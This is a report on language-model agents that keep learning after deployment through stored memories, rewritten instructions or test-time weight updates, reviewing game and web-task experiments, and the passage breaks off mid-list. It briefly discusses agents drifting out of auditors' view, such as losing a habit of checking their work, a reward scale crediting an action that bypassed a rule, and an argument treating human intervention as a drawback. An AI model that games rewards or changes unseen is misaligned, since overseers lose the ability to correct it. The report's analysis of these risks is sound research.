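# Language-model agents that keep learning after release: test-time reinforcement learning, injected memory and human oversight

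## How a learning agent differs from a frozen model

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a neural network that produces text, to carry out tasks in several steps. The developer normally trains the model, tests it, fixes its weights (the numbers in the network learned during training) and releases it. The result is a frozen model, whose weights stay the same however many people use it. Some agents, however, keep changing after release. They save records of earlier tasks, put lessons from those records into later prompts, edit their own instructions, or alter the model's weights. An agent that undergoes lasting changes of this kind is a learning agent. The difference matters for predicting and controlling an agent's behavior, because test results apply only to the version tested, and a learning agent may differ from that version within a week.

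### The agent loop

Besides the model, an agent has a prompt, some tools and a loop. The prompt is all the text the model receives before producing its next output: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and a record of what has happened so far. Tools are programs the model can call, such as a web search or a command line. A program often called the harness runs the loop. It sends the prompt to the model, carries out the action the model requests, adds the result (the observation) to the prompt, and repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out.

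*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this loop a form that many later agents adopted. At step *t* the agent has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), the sequence of observations and actions so far, and it draws its next action from a policy π(*aₜ* | *cₜ*), which gives each possible action a probability. *ReAct* added "thoughts" to the possible actions. A thought is a line of reasoning that changes nothing in the outside world but joins the context, and so affects later actions. The experiments mainly used a frozen model, Google's PaLM-540B, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

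The remaining vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines these terms for text adventure games. An episode is one playthrough, usually capped at 110 steps. Its trajectory is the full record of observations, actions and rewards, and its return is the sum of the rewards. The agents play the same game several times in a row, and the game resets to an identical start each time, so any steady improvement has to come from something the agent kept.

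### Where experience can stay

A learning agent can keep its experience in three main places. The first is a trajectory buffer, a store of past trajectories that the agent can search later or train on. The second is the prompt, where the harness inserts part of an old transcript, or a lesson from one, when a new task begins. This is memory injection, which here means a design feature, not an attack. The third is the model's weights. Agents can also keep experience in instruction files, which a coding agent might read at the start of every job, and in tools, such as useful scripts they wrote earlier and can call again.

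Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, cover all of these with one rule. Write Π for the whole agent (its model, context, tools and the structure that connects them), τ for the latest trajectory and *r* for the feedback on it. Then

Π′ = *f*(Π, τ, *r*).

The next agent is a function of the current agent, what it just did, and how that went. Feedback can be a number or a written comment, and it can come from outside or from the agent's own evaluation. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that build on one another, splits the rule in a way that is more useful for safety questions:

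(θ′, *s*′) = *U*(θ, *s*, *e*).

Here θ stands for the weights, *s* for everything the agent stores outside them, and *e* for the available experience. If *U* returns both θ and *s* unchanged, the agent is a frozen model without a store, and it carries nothing over from one task to the next. If *U* changes only *s*, the agent is learning even though the model is still frozen.

Researchers define "frozen" differently. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, reserves the term for systems with no adaptation, whose outputs follow the same distribution for every user at every time. *Continual Learning Exam* calls a model frozen if its weights are fixed, even if other parts of the system change. This report uses the second definition, although it awkwardly allows a frozen model to be part of an agent whose behaviour changes daily.

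### A locked door, tried twice

In an invented text game, the agent has twenty moves. It starts in a hall with a locked door, and the key is under a mat in the kitchen. Taking the key earns one point, and getting through the door earns ten. On its first attempt, the agent types "open door" eleven times and gets the same refusal each time. It then wanders into the kitchen, lifts the mat, takes the key, and runs out of moves on the way back. It scores one point, and the game resets.

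A frozen model without a memory store starts its second attempt with the same prompt and weights, so it has the same policy. Because the policy is a set of probabilities, the second attempt may go better by luck, but it is no more likely to succeed than the first.

With a trajectory buffer, the harness keeps the whole first transcript on disk, which affects the agent only if it reaches the prompt. When the agent comes to the door again, a search step has to match the situation to the old transcript and copy in the relevant part, where the model can read about the mat and the key, along with eleven refusals. He et al. use a more condensed store. After each episode, their system logs the actions that came just before a rise in the score, and when the same situation recurs, it can insert a hint that "unlock door with key" worked before. In the invented game, the log would include taking the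 key but not unlocking the door, because the agent never got that far.

An agent that writes lessons calls the model once more after the first attempt to ask what went wrong. Suppose the answer is: "The hall door needs the key under the kitchen mat. Fetch it first." With that in the prompt, the second attempt can go straight to the kitchen. If the model had wrongly written that the door was only scenery, the second attempt would have started from that mistake. The agent might also add a broader rule to its instruction file, such as to search the neighbouring rooms before trying any locked door twice, and the rule would then apply in other games too.

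Learning in the weights is less direct. One common training rule gives each attempt credit equal to its score minus the average score of a group of attempts at the same task. With only one attempt, the score equals the average, so the credit is zero and the agent learns nothing. Suppose instead that the agent makes four attempts in parallel and only the first finds the key. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and the credits are +0.75 for the first attempt and −0.25 for each of the others. Training then raises the probability of every action in the first attempt and lowers the probability of every action in the other three. If all four wasted the same number of moves on the door, the changes to the probability of those moves roughly cancel, and the agent becomes slightly more likely to walk to the kitchen and lift the mat. The second round starts with the same prompt and slightly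 different action probabilities, but the system contains no sentence about a key.

If all four attempts had scored zero, the weights would not have changed. He et al. describe a similar real case in the game *Detective*, where an agent keeps trying to go west and the move fails every time. The reward of zero is a weak signal for reinforcement learning because most moves earn nothing anyway. Training on the agent's own good transcripts fails because the agent has none.

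### Same weights, different policy

The prompt is part of what determines the next action, so changing the stored text changes the policy even if nobody touches the weights. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, offer a clean demonstration. One of their test environments was a financial database with 44 faulty queries to repair, which the agent met one after another. On the last repair in one run, the unadapted model made sixteen attempts and looked at the database before answering in every one. The same model, with the same weights but with its own earlier successes in the prompt, also made sixteen attempts and looked in none of them. (Every attempt by both versions failed, because the grader wanted the rows in an order that the task had not specified.)

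Stored experience raised the agent's average success across all 44 tasks from 28.5 to 32.7 percent, but the agent also lost a habit of checking its work. An auditor could not have detected these changes by confirming that the weights were the ones originally tested.

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort continual learning into three levels by where the adaptation happens. At the first, information builds up within a single session and disappears when the session ends. The agent in the hall can notice its eleventh refusal and try something else, but it loses that information at the reset. The second level adds a store that lasts across sessions while the weights stay fixed. At the third, the weights change after release. A system can combine the levels, which differ in what a person can inspect. Someone can read and delete a stored lesson, but can't do the same with a weight change that makes the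 agent slightly more likely to lift mats.

Only the second and third levels make an agent a learning agent as this report uses the term. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise requires changes that shape future behaviour beyond the current session's context. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a session that runs for a month can also involve a good deal of lasting change.

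### Where the ideas came from

Forgetting is the oldest worry in the field. *Continual Learning Exam* traces it to research in 1989, which showed that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned first. One remedy was experience replay, which keeps old examples in a buffer and mixes them into later training. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) still counts replay among the four classical families of methods. Gao and colleagues point out that the buffer supplied data for adjusting the weights during training, whereas an agent's memory directly affects its choices while it works.

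Test-time training adapts a model on the input it is about to be tested on. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Sun and colleagues for the idea, and note that most such methods train for one input, one task or a fixed set, then reset. Agents that learn by updating their weights during use developed directly from the versions that keep updating over a stream of inputs.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced written lessons, in which a model read its own failed trajectory, wrote down what it should have done, and used that text in its next attempt. The weights stayed fixed, but the paper defined the policy as the model's parameters together with its memory, so the policy could change as the memory did. The memory usually held only one to three reflections because prompts were short.

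In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) turned these separate techniques into a research programme. They argued that AI was running out of useful human data and that agents would have to learn mainly from their own interactions. Language models had worked in short episodes, with little or nothing carried over between them, whereas future agents should have a single stream of experience lasting years. A footnote allows agents to adapt through either their weights or their context. Sutton has since started a business based on the idea. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported in July 2026 that he was setting out to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

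### The case for learning after release

Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that "all learning is continual" and that the rest of the field is being weird. He and his co-founder Khurram Javed base this view on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need constant updating.

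Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue against training a policy, fixing it, and retraining when performance has dropped. They argue that in most real settings an agent cannot reach the best possible policy, because the agent is too small to represent it or the training is too short to find it. Yet many released systems still receive a signal of how well they are doing, such as completed rides or accepted suggestions. The paper concludes that the best agent never stops learning, because an agent that receives such a signal can always use it to improve.

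They give four reasons why an agent needs to keep learning. The agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommender alters its users' tastes. The surroundings also change on their own, people revise what they want from the agent, and situations arise that no training run contained. Where none of these reasons applies, they accept a fixed policy. For example, a program that has provably solved checkers has nothing left to learn.

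Behdin and colleagues' best evidence comes from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers to riders with a policy that updates itself from live results. Every match moves a driver and so changes the next matching problem. The system added more than $30 million a year in revenue. Their other main commercial case is Cursor Tab, a code-completion product whose developer collects fresh feedback and releases an updated model every couple of hours. Both are very different from an agent working through a forty-step task for one user, because their feedback is fast, plentiful and easy to count. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to settings where the signal "exists and can be trusted," which is a demanding condition for a general-purpose assistant.

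Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a language-model agent using a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four environments. They scored it on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. The agent succeeded 28.8 percent of the time without adaptation. Updating the weights by reinforcement learning raised this to 37.0 percent, the best method of keeping old attempts in the prompt to 49.4 percent, and the two together to 51.6 percent. Learning from use clearly helped, and most of the gain needed no change to the weights. How far this generalises is unsettled, because *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested a broad set of sequential tasks and found prompt-based methods alone insufficient in most regimes.

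Behdin and colleagues also respond to objections, including that companies already adapt their systems by retraining them. They accept periodic retraining as a legitimate form of continual learning, but say the main difference is whether people outside the system or a rule inside it triggers the update. They prefer an internal rule because letting people decide when to update limits the agent to what humans know.

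Another objection is that a fixed policy is safer, because testers can examine it at length and catalogue its failures before anyone relies on it. Behdin and colleagues reply that the world changes anyway, so a fixed policy either degrades or needs human intervention, and both carry risks. This shows that freezing a system is not automatically safe, but not that letting it update itself is safer. They also treat human intervention as a drawback, although the chance to intervene is much of what people responsible for oversight want. Their practical advice is more cautious than their thesis, as they recommend monitoring continuously for drift and keeping a fallback policy ready in case the learner misbehaves.

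Silver and Sutton write that an agent that keeps learning could notice when its behavior upsets people and adjust, and that its designers could gradually correct a badly chosen reward. But an agent that pursues long-term goals on its own for months gives people, by default, fewer chances to intervene, so they conclude that it would need to meet "a high bar of trust."

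## Game experiments with stored experience and frozen weights

An agent in ordinary use may do better this month than last without having learned anything, because its tasks became easier, its users phrased their requests better, or the developer replaced the model. Resetting a game to the same start, as in the EvoTest experiments, rules out these explanations. Besides learning, the main remaining explanation is luck, because a language model samples its actions. Experimenters therefore run many attempts and compare the agent with a copy that keeps nothing from earlier attempts.

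### Fifty attempts at one game

Jericho is a collection of text adventures in which the player reads a description of a place and types a command. The games are hard for language models, since many necessary moves earn no points and a single wrong move can make a game unwinnable. He and colleagues built their test of learning on six of them: *Detective*, *Library*, *Zork I*, *Zork III*, *Balances* and *Temple*. A session consists of 50 consecutive episodes of one game. Plotting the score of each episode gives a learning curve, which they condense into one number, the area under the curve (AUC):

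AUC = [*R*(1) + *R*(2) + … + *R*(*K*)] / (*K* × *R*max)

Here *R*(*e*) is the score in episode *e*, *K* is the number of episodes and *R*max is the highest score the game allows. An agent that averages half the available points over the session has an AUC of 0.5. Learning earlier raises the AUC, as does learning more. An agent that plays well from the start without improving also gets a high AUC, so learning has to be measured by the gap between the agent and its non-learning copy. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, that copy averaged 0.11 across the six games.

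### From old transcripts to a walkthrough

The simplest learner pasted all its old transcripts into the prompt and dropped the oldest when space ran out. This raised the average AUC only from 0.11 to 0.13. Searching the transcripts for passages that resembled the current situation worked somewhat better, and condensing them into a running summary worked better still. Agents that wrote lessons in the style of *Reflexion* reached 0.32. All these agents drew on their own past play of the same game, so much of the benefit came from how they processed that record before the next attempt.

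| What the agent keeps | *Detective* | *Zork I* | Average of six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Full transcripts | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Transcripts, searched for relevant passages | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| A running summary | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Written lessons (*Reflexion*) | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| A rewritten configuration (EvoTest) | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

EvoTest, He and colleagues' own system, revises almost everything around the model. One model plays the game. After each episode, a second model, OpenAI's o3 in the main experiments, reads the whole transcript and proposes new versions of the player's configuration. It can rewrite the standing instructions, add to a log of actions that raised the score, and change settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the player's choices are. It can also rewrite small routines, some in Python, that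 summarise progress or determine when the player consults the log.

The system then has to choose between the old configuration and the new ones. It picks the configuration χ with the highest value of

μ(χ) + β √(log *N* / (1 + *n*(χ))),

where μ(χ) is the configuration's average score so far, *n*(χ) is how often the system has tried it, *N* is the number of episodes played and β sets the taste for novelty. An untried configuration gets a bonus that shrinks with use, and because the previous one stays in the pool, the agent can fall back on it if a rewrite turns out badly. When He and colleagues replaced this rule with a greedy choice, the AUC on *Detective* fell from 0.94 to 0.68. One lucky score could commit the agent to a poor configuration.

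In *Library*, the instructions began as a single line telling the player to explore systematically and examine objects. By episode 11 they were a numbered route worth 19 points. By the last episode the route was worth 24 points, and the instructions also listed things to leave alone, such as the security gates, which trap the player in an endless request for clarification. Without instruction rewriting, the AUC on *Detective* dropped to 0.52, whereas removing the log of successful actions only lowered it to 0.82. Most of what EvoTest learned was therefore in the instructions, which are plain text that a person could read.

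The average score of 94 percent on *Detective* over the whole session is hard to reconcile with the run from which He and colleagues print excerpts. In that run, the instructions for the final episode describe a route worth 330 of 360 points, or 92 percent. As late as episode 22, the agent had only part of the route and was wasting turns on the right wording for firing a gun. The ranking of the methods is less doubtful, since it held across all six games and over five repeated runs.

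Better models gained more from the same procedure. On three of the games, the frozen agent's average rose only from 0.12 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.17 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while EvoTest's rose from 0.47 to 0.57. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 several times, but the comparison suggests that stored experience still helps when the model is stronger. Even with GPT-5.1, EvoTest collected only about a quarter of the points in *Zork I*.

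### Giving each memory a value

EvoTest's log records that an action came just before a rise in the score, but not whether recalling that fact later helps. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a running estimate of usefulness to every memory. Each memory is stored as a triplet (*z*, *e*, *Q*). The intent *z* is the request the agent was handling, the experience *e* is a solution or a summary of what happened, and the utility *Q* estimates how well the agent does when it uses this memory on similar requests.

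Retrieval has two stages. For a new request *s*, the system first discards every memory whose intent is not similar enough to *s* and keeps the closest few of the rest. It then ranks these candidates by

score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × *Q*,

with both quantities expressed as standard deviations above or below the average of the candidates. At λ = 0.5, a memory that is one standard deviation below average in similarity but two above in utility scores 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so it beats an average candidate. The top few memories go into the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found this even weighting best. Ranking by similarity alone let in memories that looked relevant and didn't help, while ranking by utility alone made performance erratic.

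After the task, the system updates the utility of every memory that it placed in the prompt:

*Q*new = *Q*old + α(*r* − *Q*old),

where *r* is the reward and the learning rate α sets how far one result can move the estimate. Take a stored method for renaming files in bulk, with invented values of *Q* = 0.5 and α = 0.2, and let success earn 1 and failure 0.

1. The agent uses the memory and succeeds. *Q* becomes 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.60.
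2. It uses the memory again and fails. *Q* becomes 0.60 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.60) = 0.48.
3. It succeeds the third time. *Q* becomes 0.48 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.584.

The order of results matters because the latest always counts most, so two successes followed by a failure would leave *Q* at 0.544. This helps when the world changes, but it also keeps the estimate from settling. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a frozen model and an unchanging mix of tasks, *Q* is right on average and its variance eventually stays below α/(2 − α) times the variance of the reward. For a memory that leads to success half the time, with α = 0.2, this allows *Q* to vary around its true value with a standard deviation of up to about 0.17, however long the agent runs.

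A more practical weakness is that all the memories in a prompt share credit for the outcome. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a useless memory's estimated utility rises if it often appears beside a good one. The estimates were still informative, as tasks attempted with memories in the lowest utility band succeeded 21.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.1 percent for the highest band. About 12 percent of the memories in the highest band recorded failures, probably because a near miss can contain a good procedure with one bad step.

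MemRL also used repeated tasks, although not on Jericho. Its agent went through the same sets of tasks ten times, in coding, operating a computer, querying databases, navigating a simulated household and answering expert-level questions. In the last round it succeeded on 77.2 percent of tasks on average, against 63.1 percent without memory. Over all ten rounds it solved 79.8 percent at least once. An agent without memory solved 74.3 percent at least once in ten independent attempts, so a good part of the 79.8 percent came from trying again.

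### Turning past outcomes into probabilities

In both MemRL and EvoTest, the stored experience ends up as text, which the model may ignore. JitRL, introduced in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), instead uses stored experience to change the model's action probabilities directly. It stores triplets (*s*, *a*, *G*), each consisting of a condensed description of a situation, the action taken there and the return that followed.

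To fill the store, another model call reads each finished episode and gives every step a reward *r*. The return at step *t* adds up the rewards from there on, with later ones counting for less:

*Gₜ* = *rₜ* + γ*rₜ*₊₁ + γ²*rₜ*₊₂ + …

In Jericho γ was 0.5, so a reward three moves later counted for an eighth. When the agent reaches a new situation *s*, the system finds the ten or so most similar stored situations and calculates

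- V̂(*s*), the average return across all of them;
- Q̂(*s*, *a*), the average return across those in which the agent took action *a*;
- Â(*s*, *a*) = Q̂(*s*, *a*) − V̂(*s*), the estimated advantage of that action.

A language model gives each option a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. JitRL adds the advantage to the logit *z*:

*z*′(*s*, *a*) = *z*(*s*, *a*) + βÂ(*s*, *a*).

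The constant β sets how strongly experience can override the model. In one example from *Zork I*, the player is in a deafeningly loud room with a platinum bar. Taking the bar fails because of the noise, but typing "echo" quiets the room. The frozen model gave "take platinum bar" a logit of 0.92 and "echo" 0.30, so if these were the only two options, it would choose the bar about 65 percent of the time. After the adjustment, the logits were 0.42 and 1.50, and it would choose "echo" about 75 percent of the time.

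Li and colleagues prove that this addition is the exact solution to a standard problem in reinforcement learning. The task is to find the policy π′ that maximises

the average of Â under π′ − (1/β) × *D*(π′ ‖ π),

where π is the frozen model's policy and *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π′ departs from it. Setting the derivative to zero for each action gives log π′ = log π + βÂ + a constant, which is the same rule in logits. No weight changes at any point. Where a commercial model hides its logits, the system asks the model for confidence scores and adjusts those.

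The proof shows that the adjustment is optimal for the advantages it is given, so if the evaluating model credits the wrong move, JitRL will make that move more likely. Li and colleagues also show that the estimates converge on the true values, but only as the store grows without limit and the policy stops shifting, which fifty episodes cannot guarantee. With a fixed probability, the system gives an untried action the average value plus a bonus that shrinks as it gathers more records of similar situations. Otherwise it gives the action a value of zero.

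### Memory against weight updates

The obvious rival is an agent that updates its weights while it plays. Both He and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested one with GRPO, which credits each attempt against its group's average, as in the locked-door example. (The two papers come largely from the same group in Singapore and share four authors, so they are not fully independent checks on each other.)

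In He and colleagues' main results, EvoTest averaged 0.47 across the six games, compared with 0.32 for *Reflexion*, 0.30 for online GRPO and 0.11 for the frozen agent. Better models account for a good deal of EvoTest's lead over GRPO. The GRPO agent used Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, because nobody outside Google can retrain Gemini. When Qwen3-32B filled both roles in EvoTest, the averages over three games were 0.35 for EvoTest and 0.31 for GRPO, and GRPO was slightly ahead on *Balances*. With o3 again writing the revisions, EvoTest averaged 0.40.

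Li and colleagues ran a similar check. These are average game scores over 50 episodes:

| Method | Model | *Library* | *Zork I* | *Zork III* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| *Reflexion* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.4 | 26.1 | 1.4 |
| EvoTest | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.5 | 46.8 | 2.6 |
| JitRL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9 | 53.0 | 3.1 |
| JitRL | Qwen3-32B | 20.8 | 42.1 | 2.3 |
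| Online GRPO | Qwen3-32B | 13.6 | 16.2 | 1.1 |

On the same model, JitRL still scored highest in all three games, but the GRPO agent was poorly tuned. When Li and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on *Zork I*, the best averaged 40.7, nearly equal to JitRL's 42.1. It used a learning rate ten times higher and 64 attempts per update instead of eight. Li and colleagues compare the 40.7 with a JitRL score of 53.0, although their main results attribute that score to Gemini. The tuned agent needed 3,200 episodes to reach its score, compared with 50 for JitRL.

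These experiments therefore show that agents learn faster from memory than from weight updates, but they provide much less evidence about which method eventually scores higher. Speed matters a lot after release, when an agent may meet a particular task only a few times. Memory is also quicker to change. One EvoTest revision took 20 to 30 seconds, while a weight update after one episode took 5 to 10 minutes on four high-end graphics processors.

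With plenty of training tasks, training the weights can work better than storing experience. Li and colleagues compared both kinds of learning on WebArena, a set of working websites on which agents carry out everyday tasks. They let each method learn from one group of tasks and then tested it on 165 others, using the same Llama model for every method. The untrained model succeeded on 12.7 percent, JitRL on 40.9 percent and WebRL, which trains the weights, on 46.1 percent. WebRL's training cost about $9,900, against $200 for JitRL. In a comparison using a smaller Llama model, where the methods could learn only from five attempts at each test task, JitRL led by 33.0 to 27.3 percent.

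### Getting past a familiar score

A method that favours whatever worked before can stall. If opening the first door has earned points in every episode, an agent like JitRL will keep opening it and may never find the move that leads further. *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called EARN, which records the score that the agent has already reached more than once. EARN gives little credit to actions that only lead back to that score and much more to actions that lead beyond it.

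When the score rises after a run of *L* moves, the move in position *i* receives

*cᵢ* = (1 − *i*/*L*) × *ℓ* + (*i*/*L*) × *h*.

For new progress, *h* is 1 and *ℓ* is a small positive number. For repeated progress, *h* is a reduced credit and *ℓ* is zero. Suppose a run has four moves, with *ℓ* set to 0.2 for new progress and *h* set to 0.2 for repeated progress. The moves would get credits of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 if the run made new progress, and 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 if it reached a familiar score. EARN combines these credits with a second set from every episode and uses the result to shift the model's action probabilities, much as JitRL does.

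Near the end of a session, EARN stops exploring and replays its best stored route one action at a time, as long as each situation matches the record. Sun and colleagues measured the average score over the last four episodes in five Jericho games, five tasks from the simulated laboratory ScienceWorld, and the survival game Crafter. EARN came first or tied for first in 31 of 33 settings.

In the last four episodes on Jericho, the agent replayed stored actions in 79 to 86 percent of the cases where the language model would normally have proposed actions. This is a sensible way to score well on an identical game, and it saves model calls. But the final score then measures how well the agent stored a route, and is weak evidence of how it would decide in a situation it had not seen.

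### Training the note-taker

The systems so far rely on general-purpose models to write or score their memories. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, trained a model specifically for the job. Their system, MEMOPILOT, has a player and a separate memory writer. After game *t* the writer reads the record of that game, *eₜ*, and its own previous note, and produces a new note:

*mₜ* = *G*(*eₜ*, *mₜ*₋₁).

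This note, of at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words), is all the player retains from earlier games. Before the test, reinforcement learning adjusted the writer's weights, crediting each note according to the result of the next game compared with the results of parallel runs. The player's weights stayed fixed throughout. During the test the writer's weights were fixed too, so only the note changed. MEMOPILOT is thus a learning agent with frozen weights, although its writer was trained beforehand to help it learn.

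The games were rock-paper-scissors and two-player limit Texas hold'em poker. The opponents were language models instructed to follow particular strategies, such as a fixed sequence of throws or a habit of raising at certain stages. The test opponents were different from the training opponents. A match of rock-paper-scissors had six rounds, and the score was rounds won minus rounds lost. In poker, the players swapped seats and replayed the same cards, which removes most of the luck of the deal. The scores below are averages over five consecutive games played by Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model.

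| What the player receives | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Full record of earlier games | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| Notes from the same writer, untrained | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| A true description of the opponent's strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| A counter-strategy written by experienced human players | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Notes from the trained writer | 3.28 | 2.03 |

Surprisingly, the player in the fourth row lost at poker even though it knew exactly what its opponent was doing, because it could not turn the facts into good decisions. The trained writer's notes gave instructions the player could follow. When another model rewrote those notes in more polished English without changing their content, the scores fell slightly in rock-paper-scissors, to 3.12, and somewhat more in poker, to 1.65. Most of the notes' value therefore came from their content, and some came from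 wording that happened to suit the player. The notes also raised the poker score of Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that the writer had never been paired with, from −1.46 to 1.31.

Cai and colleagues separated the effects of training and format. Their notes have three parts: an analysis of the opponent, a list of current beliefs and how well confirmed each is, and advice for the next game. In poker, an untrained writer using this format scored −0.23 chips per game, a trained writer using free text scored 1.04, and a trained writer using the format scored 2.03. Training therefore added about 2.3 chips per game and the format about one. Rewarding a note for the results of all later games, instead of only the next one, cut the score to 0.61, probably because luck in future deals obscured the note's effect.

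When the agent played five games of rock-paper-scissors against one opponent and then met another, it scored 2.56, lower than the 3.28 it achieved starting fresh, because notes about the old opponent interfered. In poker the earlier games helped, perhaps because some advice applied to both opponents, and because the fresh agent plays its first game with an empty note. Switching opponents every two games lowered the poker score to 1.21. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the writer's caution. It waits for evidence before abandoning a belief, which keeps it from overreacting to flukes but makes it slow to adapt when an opponent deliberately reverses strategy.

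### Beyond the replayed game

The best test of whether an agent has learned something general is to freeze its memory store and give it new tasks. Zhang and colleagues did this with MemRL on four of their task sets. The table shows MemRL's gain over an agent without memory, in percentage points, on repeated tasks and on new ones.

| Tasks | Gain on repeated tasks | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
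| Coding | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Operating a computer | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Querying databases | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Simulated household | 17.2 | 14.3 |

Nearly all the benefit carried over in the household and database tasks, because the same few procedures recur, but most of it disappeared in coding. The expert-level questions, from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, have little in common with one another. MemRL improved by 21 points when these questions were repeated, but an agent that used only its earlier attempts at the same question did just as well. Memory across tasks helps little with such questions, and a stored correct solution may amount to a stored answer.

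Li and colleagues found a similar spread on WebArena when they let agents retrieve memories only from other tasks. JitRL raised success from 36.4 to 55.0 percent on a Reddit-like forum, but only from 37.3 to 38.7 percent on a copy of the software site GitLab. EvoTest, which was strong in the text adventures, scored 18.8 percent on the shopping site, where an agent without memory scored 23.4 percent. EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions after each task, which may help if the agent is about to repeat that task but mislead it if the next task is different.

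MEMOPILOT's approach also helped modestly with programming. Cai and colleagues tested it on StreamBench, a benchmark in which agents receive a stream of tasks with feedback. Each of 32 episodes contained five tasks on the same database or the same Python library, and the agent had four tries at each task. Success rose from 69.5 to 73.5 percent on the database tasks and from 50.0 to 56.3 percent on the Python tasks. The agent did slightly worse with notes from an untrained writer than with no notes. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because with only 160 tasks the gains amount to at most ten tasks in either group.

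The timing of retrieval also matters, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AdaMEM*. Their agent draws on a store of successful attempts that the researchers filled before the test and did not change during it. It is therefore not a learning agent in the sense used here, but it does show how old experience affects new tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent without memory scored 71.4 out of 100. Retrieving a past attempt at the start of each task lowered the score to 65.4, and retrieving a ready-made strategy lowered it to 68.6. The agent had seen only the home page at that point, so it often retrieved something irrelevant. AdaMEM writes a new strategy when needed, and it scored 74.2.

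AdaMEM's gain was larger in unfamiliar simulated homes, where success rose from 46.8 to 58.2 percent. In a test that involved searching documents for answers, the score rose from 39.7 to 41.1 percent, a gain small enough to be noise. When the model in another variant wrote strategies for familiar homes without consulting past attempts, it succeeded 34.8 percent of the time, compared with 45.2 percent for the agent with no memory. Some of these strategies were based on misreadings of what the environment had reported.

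These results, together with the gains that Mirtaheri and colleagues measured, show that agents with frozen models can learn useful things from varied work. The size of the benefit depends heavily on how closely the next task resembles earlier ones, and the resemblance is closest in a game that resets to the same position.

### What the reset leaves out

He and colleagues describe their system's lessons as a form of overfitting to one game. A rule about unlocking a door with a particular key may fail if the key is in another room. In the locked-door game from the previous section, an agent with a note that the key is under the kitchen mat would get full marks every time, but it would still look under the mat if the key were moved to the garden. Rising scores on one game therefore don't show whether an agent has learned to search or has only memorized where the key is.

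The reset also undoes the agent's mistakes. In *Zork III* the player comes to a cliff, and the frozen model's first choice is to climb down, which kills the character. JitRL's memory steers the agent towards tying a rope to the railing first. The agent can learn this from a fatal fall because the game then resets. An agent that deletes a customer's files may learn just as much from the mistake, but the files stay deleted. High scores after fifty attempts are therefore little evidence of whether an agent can learn safely from the first attempt.

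Games also provide plenty of feedback. Jericho keeps score, and in JitRL's experiments the game engine also supplied a list of valid actions at every step. On WebArena, a language model had to score each action from −3 to +3, based on how useful it was to the task and how certain the model was. Someone running an office assistant would have to rely on judgments like these, or on users who may not notice an error for weeks. A usefulness scale can also give the top score to an action that helped with the task by bypassing a rule.

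Finally, a game has one objective and one player, whereas an agent at work may serve several people whose wishes conflict, and a lesson from one person's task can enter another's prompt. The closest case here is MEMOPILOT's switch of opponents, where stale notes lowered its rock-paper-scissors score by about a fifth. That drop was easy to see because every match produced a number. A change in how readily an agent follows harmful requests would not affect a game score, and detecting it requires safety tests before and after the agent has learned.

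## Training experiments that change the weights during use

An agent that updates its weights by reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and the central difficulty is finding one when nobody supplies the right answer. In Jericho, the agent sees its score after every move, but a person who asks an assistant to solve an equation usually has no answer key. Researchers have derived rewards from agreement among the model's own answers, from the model's evaluation of its own actions, and from what the user or the computer does next. One method from 2026 uses no reward and instead trains the model on the transcript of the task in progress.

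### Rewarding agreement

If a model answers the same hard question many times, its most common answer is usually right more often than a single attempt. TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, turns this into a reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use this procedure for each question:

1. The model answers 64 times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
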